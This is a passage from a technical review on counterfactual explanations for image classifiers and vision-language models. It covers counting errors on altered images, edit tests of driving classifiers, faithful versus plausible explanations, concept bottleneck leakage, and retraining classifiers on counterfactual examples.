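| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16 models, up to mid-2026 | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |

Every generation of models in the table did much worse when the picture contradicted what is usually true. The table doesn't show whether models have improved, because the pictures and questions differ between tests. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

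In 77% of the errors that Alzahrani and colleagues recorded on altered pictures, the model gave the normal number for that object. If the models simply counted badly, their wrong answers would vary. Models also overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the normal number in about two thirds of cases when the editor had removed a part but in only 22% to 36% when it had added one. This matters for semantic edits because many of them are deletions.

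The models seem to get the normal number from recognising the object in the picture rather than from the wording of the question, because asking about an "animal" instead of a "parrot" made almost no difference. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, the average accuracy of their five models rose from 17% to 38%.

### Can the models see the unusual detail?

Several results suggest that vision-language models can often detect the number of legs in an image, even when they answer incorrectly. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' vision components, and it got the number of legs right 95% of the time, so the information was present before the language component produced an answer. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL got none of the altered animals right, but almost always counted correctly in a version of the animal test that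 had no familiar number to default to.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, explain this by distinguishing two ways of reaching an answer. To say how many legs a peacock has, a model can count the legs in the picture, or it can recognise a peacock and recall that birds have two. In simplified form, the chance of a correct answer is

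P(correct) = P(count) × P(correct if it counts) + P(recall) × P(correct if it recalls).

Suppose a model counts a peacock's legs 40% of the time, recalls the usual number 60% of the time, and never miscounts. It will get every normal peacock right, because both methods give two. If the peacock has three legs, recalling is always wrong, and the model's accuracy falls to 40%. We therefore can't tell from a perfect score on normal pictures how often the model counted the legs.

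If this account is right, anything that makes the model count more often should help with altered pictures but make little difference on normal ones. Wang and colleagues tested this by putting worked examples in the prompt, such as a five-legged dog with the answer "5". With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 percentage points on altered pictures and 2.9 on normal ones. Smaller versions gained less.

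Vo and colleagues had also tried worked examples and found they didn't help. The two studies used different models, and Wang and colleagues also mixed normal and altered examples and balanced the possible answers, so a model couldn't do well just by adding one to the usual number.

Telling a model to look carefully helps less. Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some pictures were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw. The models' average accuracy on altered pictures rose from 49.5% to 53.8%. People scored about the same with and without the warning.

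### Does thinking bring models closer to people?

In the driving test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed more edits when it wrote out its reasoning first. Spanos and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of putting visual cues into words, but they didn't test that explanation. They could have compared the model's accuracy on unedited photographs with and without written reasoning, or read what it wrote before it answered "Stop".

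They also say that thinking makes the model's decisions more random, citing a fall in the importance score of its top concept from 0.40 to 0.32. But that fall is no larger than the combined uncertainty of the two scores, which is √(0.06² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.08 based on the reported values.

The delay has other possible explanations. A model that reasons at length may find more reasons to stop, such as a pedestrian near the kerb, or it may detect flaws left by the editor and answer more cautiously. The pictures may also account for part of the delay, since people also changed their answers later on the thinking model's sequences.

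Thinking helped a little on altered objects. When Alzahrani and colleagues turned it on for four open models, the models' average accuracy on altered pictures rose by 3.8 points. Vo and colleagues found that accuracy rose to about 40% as the reasoning got longer, and then fell. They attribute the fall to overthinking, but models may also reason for longer about questions they find hard.

These results count against the idea that reasoning in words always harms vision. They don't establish what happened in the driving test, because a model can count legs one at a time in words, but it may be harder to judge in words whether a road is clear. The simplest test would be to give Claude the same edited driving pictures with thinking on and off, and read its reasoning wherever the answers differ.

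### Why can a model pass the driving test and fail the others?

In the driving test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from "Stop" to "Move" at nearly the same edit as people, yet it did not detect a fifth leg on any animal. Both results can be correct, because the driving test supports only the claim that certain Claude models, given a certain instruction, switch between two labels at roughly the same point as people. A model could do this in several ways and still differ from people elsewhere.

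With only two labels, most differences in what a model detects in a scene don't affect its answer. If an editor removes the car from the lane, a model that miscounts the parked cars, or still detects a pedestrian who is no longer on the pavement, will answer "Move" like everyone else. If asked for a one-sentence description instead, the model might well mention that pedestrian.

Claude's instruction also specified what the label depends on. Wen and colleagues asked only what might be happening, so each model had to select which objects to mention. Size and contrast can influence the answer more when the question is this open.

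The driving test might not show whether size and position influenced Claude's answers. A car that blocks the lane is usually large and near the centre of the picture, so a model that gave too much weight to size and position would still respond to the same object as people. Pictures in which a small object decides the label, such as a distant red light, would be a better test.

Describing a scene is also a different task from deciding what to do in it. Two drivers can stop for the same car and then describe the street quite differently. The groups of people that Wen and colleagues compared disagreed about the most important object in 27% of scenes, so a model can describe a scene differently from people without misunderstanding it.

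Finally, removing a car leaves an ordinary empty road, so a model can answer correctly by relying on what roads usually look like, whereas relying on what pumas usually look like gives the wrong answer for a five-legged one. To test whether a model relies on such expectations in a driving scene, an editor could replace the car with something rarely found on a road, such as a sofa. People would still answer "Stop". If a model answered "Move", it would probably have learned which objects usually block a lane rather than how to detect whether a lane is blocked.

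## What does a mismatch mean for explaining a classifier?

Suppose a company explains its driving classifier to a safety inspector with two real photographs. One shows a car in the lane, and the classifier labelled it "Stop". The other shows an empty road, and the classifier labelled it "Move". The company concludes that the classifier would have returned "Move" if the car had been absent. The photographs don't establish this, because nobody has removed the car from the first one and run the classifier again. When Spanos and colleagues removed the car from a scene and ran DenseNet-121 again, it still returned "Stop".

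They consider it more harmful to assume that a classifier uses human concepts than to offer an adversarial example as an explanation. An inspector who sees a few scattered pixels flip the label can tell that she still doesn't know what the classifier responds to. But if the explanation mentions a car, she has little reason to ask further and may approve a classifier whose decision to stop depends on something else.

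### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers often confuse. An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what led the model to its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. They imagine a judge who receives a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a convincing explanation that doesn't describe how the program made the prediction. They say a plausible but unfaithful explanation like this may be the worst case.

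"Because of the car" is such an explanation for DenseNet in the scene above. The same explanation is plausible for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which switched to "Move" when the car was removed, and it is also faithful as far as one edit can show. For Claude 3 Haiku, the edits suggested "Because of the roadside vegetation", which is an implausible reason to stop but may well be faithful.

People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who could do so would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also help users make better decisions without being faithful. For example, a program could highlight random nouns and verbs whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model only when the highlighting looks sensible, and their decisions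 would improve, even though the highlighting never shows what the model used.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) equates plausibility with persuasiveness. People explain things for many purposes besides persuasion, such as teaching, assigning blame or checking someone's understanding. The paper therefore treats the pursuit of plausible explanations as an ethical issue.

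The survey in the driving test measures where people would change the label, not faithfulness. The evidence about faithfulness comes from the classifier's label after each edit. Comparing the survey with those labels shows whether a faithful explanation of this classifier would also make sense to people.

### What each result allows us to tell a user

The table gives a statement that each possible result of an edit test would support.

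| Result | What we can tell the user |
|---|---|
| The classifier and people flip at the same edit | "When we removed the car, the label changed to 'Move'." |
| The classifier flips later | "Removing the car wasn't enough. The label changed after we had also removed the pavement and a building." |
| The classifier flips earlier | "The label changed when we removed one car, although another still blocked the lane." |
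| The classifier never flips | "None of the edits we tried changed the label." |
| The classifier flips at an edit people find irrelevant | "The label changed when we removed the trees." |

All of these statements describe what happened to one picture. Supporting a general statement such as "it stops for cars" requires testing many scenes and controlling for the effects of the image editor.

Late flips are easy to misreport. An explanation that mentions only the car is false, and one that mentions only the last edit may credit a change that merely pushed the score over the threshold. The full list of edits avoids both errors but is probably too long. We can shorten it by undoing the edits one at a time and keeping only those that bring back "Stop" when undone.

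If the label never changes, we can't conclude that the classifier ignores the concepts we edited, because it may also use something that wasn't on our list, such as motion blur. An early flip is a safety warning whatever caused it, because the classifier returned "Move" while the lane was blocked.

When an irrelevant edit flips a classifier's decision, the flip may be a good explanation of a bad classifier. Anyone can understand "it stops for trees", and an engineer can check it and try to fix the classifier. Browne and Swift give a similar example of a hiring program that relies on race. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that researchers shouldn't avoid implausible explanations, because these are the useful ones.

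Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, apply this idea to medical scans. If a small change that has nothing to do with disease makes a classifier return "tumour", an audit should expose it. They also avoid image generators, because that would mean explaining one black box with another. To change a brain scan's label from "no tumour" to "tumour", their program finds the most similar scan that the classifier labelled "tumour". It looks up which pixels were enough for that label, then shifts a small patch of the first scan towards their values until the label flips. On brain scans, this flipped the label within a fixed distance of the original in 85% of cases.

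However, people can locate a patch of altered brightness but may have no word for what it shows. A doctor would learn that a small change there is enough to flip the label, but not which features the classifier uses to identify a tumour. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the pictures useful.

We can explain even less when a classifier's flips are scattered across many concepts. Suppose we test two classifiers on 100 scenes each. The first flips in 60 scenes when the trees disappear. The second flips in response to edits to the trees in three scenes, a pole in three, the pavement in two, and so on across 40 concepts. Knowing that the first classifier responds to trees lets us predict what it will do in most new scenes. The second classifier's flips are just as real, but we can't predict the next one from any concept. We could only tell a user that its labels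 don't follow any of the concepts we tried. Spanos and colleagues describe the conventional networks in roughly these terms, although DenseNet's importance scores were close to Haiku's.

### Withholding explanations until the classifier passes a test

The simplest response is to give no explanation in human concepts until the classifier has passed an edit test. This would have protected the inspector. The test matters because calculating the minimal edits produces a sensible-looking list for any classifier, and because, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, even experts trust explanations too readily. *A Unified Study* goes further and suggests that researchers shouldn't claim faithfulness at all until someone has found a way to establish the true explanation of a network's output.

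But Jacovi and Goldberg also give a reason not to use a strict pass mark. Any explanation simplifies the model and loses information, so it will always be wrong for some inputs. They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. For example, ResNet18 flipped about as early as the Claude models on the indoor scenes, so banning concept explanations for all convolutional networks because of the driving test might have ruled out some good ones.

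It may be better to test each explanation than to test the classifier once. Suppose removing the car flips the label in 700 of 1,000 "Stop" scenes. If we tested only the classifier, a pass mark of 90% would mean withholding all 1,000 explanations, including the 700 that are true of their pictures, while a pass mark of 60% would mean giving all 1,000, including the 300 that are false. If we make the edit on every picture, we can give the 700 true explanations and report that removing the car wasn't enough in the other 300 cases. Users should also be told the overall figure of 70%, or they may take the explanation of one picture for a general rule.

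This takes more computation and a good image editor, and artifacts from the editing can still make a true explanation look false, or the reverse.

### Looking for the classifier's own concepts

We could state counterfactuals in terms of the network's hidden units instead of starting from a list of human concepts, as in Browne and Swift's example of the hubcap unit. They acknowledge that it is hard to find out what the units respond to. Some units have no recognizable meaning, and a mixture of several units may be as meaningful as a single one, so the number of combinations to examine is practically unlimited.

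Concept-discovery methods automate part of the search. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025), Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues took 400 photographs of each of ten ImageNet classes and cut them into pieces with SAM, the outlining network from the driving test. They passed each piece through a ResNet-50, masking the rest of the picture inside the network so that a filled-in background wouldn't affect the result. They grouped pieces that produced similar activity in the network. Each group is a candidate concept, which people can name by looking at its pieces.

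The method also measures how much each concept contributes to a class. Let h be the list of numbers in the last hidden layer and w the weights that turn it into the score for the class. The program splits h into one part for each concept and a remainder, so that

score = w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·h_k + w·h_rest.

The last term is the part of the score that the discovered concepts don't account for. A long list of human concepts has no such term, so it doesn't show what it leaves out.

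Grobrügge and colleagues ran separate tests of whether people understood the concepts and whether the concepts mattered to the network, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend. In the first test, 41 people saw a picture with one region highlighted and had to match it to one of five groups of pieces. They were right 70.2% of the time, against 42.9% and 31.2% with two earlier methods. To test faithfulness, the researchers hid the concepts in order of importance. The network's accuracy fell faster than with the earlier methods, as it should if the importance scores are right.

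For the class "tailed frog", one of the discovered concepts was human hands, presumably because people often hold a frog when they photograph it. Someone listing a frog's features would probably not have included hands, so an edit set built from that list would have missed them. Removing the hands from a picture and running the classifier again would show whether they can determine that picture's label.

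The method also has gaps. People found only 67.1% of the concepts recognisable. Grobrügge and colleagues suggest that some incoherent groups may arise because the network's measure of similarity differs from people's, which is the mismatch we are trying to explain. SAM was trained to divide pictures using outlines that people had drawn, so it tends to find the objects and parts that people would find. It cannot isolate motion blur or the overall brightness of a scene as a piece of the picture. Finally, the method needs the network's internal activity, which a company that sells access to a model may not reveal.

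### Building the classifier on named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network predicts a value for each named concept, such as "car in lane", and another part predicts the label from those values. We can then set "car in lane" to 0 and see whether the label changes, without editing a picture.

Oueslati and colleagues put such a concept layer inside a diffusion model, so that when a user changes "smiling" from 0 to 1, for example, the model redraws the relevant part of the face. In their test on photographs of faces, this method flipped 97.9% of the labels, compared with 99.8% for a version of DVCE, the earlier diffusion method. It changed pixel values about 31% less in total than the DVCE version, and a face detector failed on 2.4% of its pictures, compared with 3.8% of the DVCE pictures.

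A separate classifier determined whether each label had flipped, so the flip rate shows that the model can produce a smile which that classifier detects. It doesn't show that the smile explains a decision made by any person or classifier. Oueslati and colleagues call their pictures plausible, by which they mean realistic rather than convincing as explanations.

They also tried adding beards to women's faces, a combination that is rare in the training pictures. The version of DVCE flipped the label in 74.8% of cases, and their own model did so in 1.3%. They present the low rate as an advantage because their model keeps to the correlations in the data, but it is a drawback for testing a classifier. To find out whether a classifier responds to beards or to masculine faces, we need pictures that have one without the other, and this model rarely produces them.

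Concept bottlenecks have a more general problem, called leakage. Suppose the "car in lane" unit returns 0.9 when there is a car and a red light, and 0.7 when there is a car and a green light. Rounded to 0 or 1, both values correctly indicate a car. But the part of the network that chooses the label receives the unrounded value, which also encodes the colour of the light. Setting the unit to 0 then removes information about both the car and the light, so "without the car" no longer accurately describes the change.

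*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a unit for "young" that also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male". Such leaks are hard to notice because they don't make the model less accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage with the inequality

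I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, C is the true concept, Ĉ is the unit's value and Y is the label. The unit reveals more about the label than the concept itself does.

A model's accuracy can be too high to come from its concepts alone. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) checks for this by comparing the model's accuracy with the best accuracy achievable from the true concepts. If that limit is 80% and the model reaches 92%, at least 12 points must come from information that the concepts don't contain. Such information can also leak into a model whose accuracy stays below the limit. Correcting the concepts by hand may then make the predicted labels less accurate, because the correction erases the extra information.

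*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a concept bottleneck model that rounds every concept to yes or no before choosing the label, so 0.9 and 0.7 would both become yes. Rounding wouldn't help with the driving program that registered pedestrians as red lights, because the wrong concept would still be marked yes.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leaks by shuffling the concept labels among the training pictures, so that they no longer carry information about the pictures they are attached to. A model that still learns to classify accurately must be getting its information some other way. In the paper's tests, its own model showed no sign of leakage, while an existing type, LF-CBM, leaked strongly. So a concept bottleneck can work as intended, but this has to be tested. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about every model described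 as inherently interpretable.

### Retraining the classifier on its mistakes

A counterfactual that exposes a classifier's reliance on a wrong cue can also help to correct it. Researchers call such a classifier a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up signals from people. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes one method. A program alters each training picture until the classifier gives it another label. A teacher then judges whether the feature that should decide the label has changed. If it hasn't, the program adds the altered picture to the training set with its old label, retrains the classifier and repeats the process.

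For example, a classifier may have learned that blond people are women. When the program tries to turn a blond woman into "not blond", it sometimes gives her a man's face and doesn't change her hair. The teacher sees that the hair is still blond, so the training set, which had very few blond men, gains one.

One of the five tests used real laboratory data, 1,507 microscope pictures of follicles from rat ovaries. The classifier had to separate early follicles from growing ones. Biologists do this by looking at the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles are also usually larger. With 776 small early follicles and 459 large growing ones, a classifier that measured only size would be right in 1,235 of the 1,507 cases, or 82%. To reveal such shortcuts, Bender and colleagues averaged the accuracy over four groups, the small and large follicles of each type. A classifier that used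 only size would get all of two groups right and all of the other two wrong, for an average of 50%.

The table shows this average for all five tests, in percent. The misleading cues in the other four were the brightness of the background, a copyright tag, the person's sex and technical traces left by the hospital that prepared the tissue. The middle row gives the best result among the competing methods.

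| | Squares | Smiling | Blond | Cancer tissue | Follicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 51.1 | 51.3 | 72.7 | 55.3 | 65.9 |
| Best competing method | 78.6 | 68.7 | 77.5 | 81.3 | 79.8 |
| Retraining on counterfactuals | 94.5 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 78.7 | 83.9 |

Retraining on counterfactuals came first in four of the tests, although its lead for blond hair was only 1.6 points. The competing methods had the advantage of being given the correct group for every picture.

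Most of these results depended on an ideal teacher, a network trained on data without the misleading correlation. Anyone who had such a network could use it as the classifier instead. But on the pictures of squares, a human teacher also improved the classifier, while a teacher that answered at random lowered its accuracy to chance. The improvement therefore came from the teacher's judgements and not just from having more pictures.

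The method also needs good counterfactuals. When Bender and colleagues replaced their usual generator, SCE, with ACE, the classifier didn't improve on the squares or the cancer tissue. With DiME, accuracy on the cancer tissue fell from 55.3% to 48.4%.

For a network like DenseNet, this approach has an advantage over the others because the teacher doesn't need to know which cue the classifier relies on, only whether the road is clear. The edited driving scenes could serve as training pictures even if DenseNet's flips follow no concept we can name. Any picture that people label "Move" and DenseNet labels "Stop" could be added to the training set as "Move". The network might then learn that repainted road means "Move", so the training set would also need repainted scenes in which the right answer is "Stop".

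Retraining doesn't explain the old classifier's past decisions, and an applicant it rejected may still want to know why. The new classifier also needs testing. In the examples Bender and colleagues show, the counterfactuals changed the size of the follicle before retraining and its inner cells afterwards, which is encouraging.

### When people disagree about the right label

A teacher can correct a classifier only if there is a correct answer, and people disagree about whether a photograph is too private to share. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) uses counterfactuals to find out what a privacy classifier treats as private and what this reveals about its training data.

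Their method, DeX, has a vision-language model describe the photograph and a language model reduce the description to tags. It then tries removing every combination of up to three tags. It never edits the photograph. The classifier works on a list of numbers x from a network that represents pictures and text in the same way, and DeX changes those numbers:

x̂ = x − e_c.

Here e_c is the difference between the vector for a text that mentions the tags and the vector for a neutral text, scaled to length 1. Using e_c avoids inpainting traces but produces no edited picture that a person could check.

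Among photographs that the classifier had correctly labelled as private, at least one combination flipped the label for 99.4% in one collection, PrivacyAlert, and 92% in another, VISPR. But the method can make many attempts per photograph. A photograph with ten tags has 10 + 45 + 120 = 175 combinations of one, two or three tags. As a control, Baia and Cavallaro tried 200 random changes per photograph. These flipped the label for 22% of the photographs in PrivacyAlert and 46% in VISPR. When they counted only flips in which the classifier was at least 70% confident, the figures fell to 3% and 26%. The explanations for PrivacyAlert are therefore easier to trust than those for VISPR.

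The classifier is also linear, so it multiplies each number in x by a fixed weight and adds the results. Subtracting the direction for "car" therefore changes the classifier's score by the same amount in every photograph, even one without a car. The tags make the explanation fit the photograph, but the calculation doesn't measure what the particular car in it contributed.

A mismatch matters less when the aim is to study a whole collection. Baia and Cavallaro grouped the explanations by topic and found that those for PrivacyAlert were mostly about nudity, sexual content and intimate moments, while those for VISPR also covered documents, phones, people at events and cars with visible number plates. A classifier trained on PrivacyAlert might therefore label a picture of a passport "public", and its mistake would come from a narrow idea of privacy in the training data. This is useful to know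 when choosing between the two collections, even if no single explanation is exact.

The tags limit what the method can find. For some photographs of people, the language model left out the tag "people", so DeX couldn't test whether their presence was enough to make the picture private, though Baia and Cavallaro suspect that in some cases it was.

### What to report with a counterfactual explanation

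Readers can judge an explanation such as "without the car, the label would have been 'Move'" only if they know how it was tested. The report should begin with the vocabulary, the set of concepts the program could edit, and mention obvious omissions such as blur or the positions of objects. It should name the image editor and say how often people judged its edits successful. It should also give the order of the edits and say whether the program stopped at the first one that changed the label, since both affect which concept the explanation names.

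Researchers should calculate the success rate over every picture they tried, including those whose label never changed. The rate is more informative alongside the rate for irrelevant edits of the same size. If researchers compare the classifier with people, they should report how many people took part, what participants had to decide and whether participants could choose an editing step after the one where the classifier's label flipped. They should also list the controls for traces left by the image editor, including any they didn't run.

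For the scene with the removed car, a short report could read:

"We used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to edit the annotated objects in this photograph, without taking their positions into account. We made the edits in local-global order and stopped at the first flip. DenseNet-121 still returned 'Stop' after we removed the car. It returned 'Move' at step 6, when part of the pavement and a building had also disappeared. People said the label should change at step 1. Across all the driving scenes, edits in this order flipped DenseNet's label 84.8% of the time. We haven't tested whether traces of the editing affected the result."
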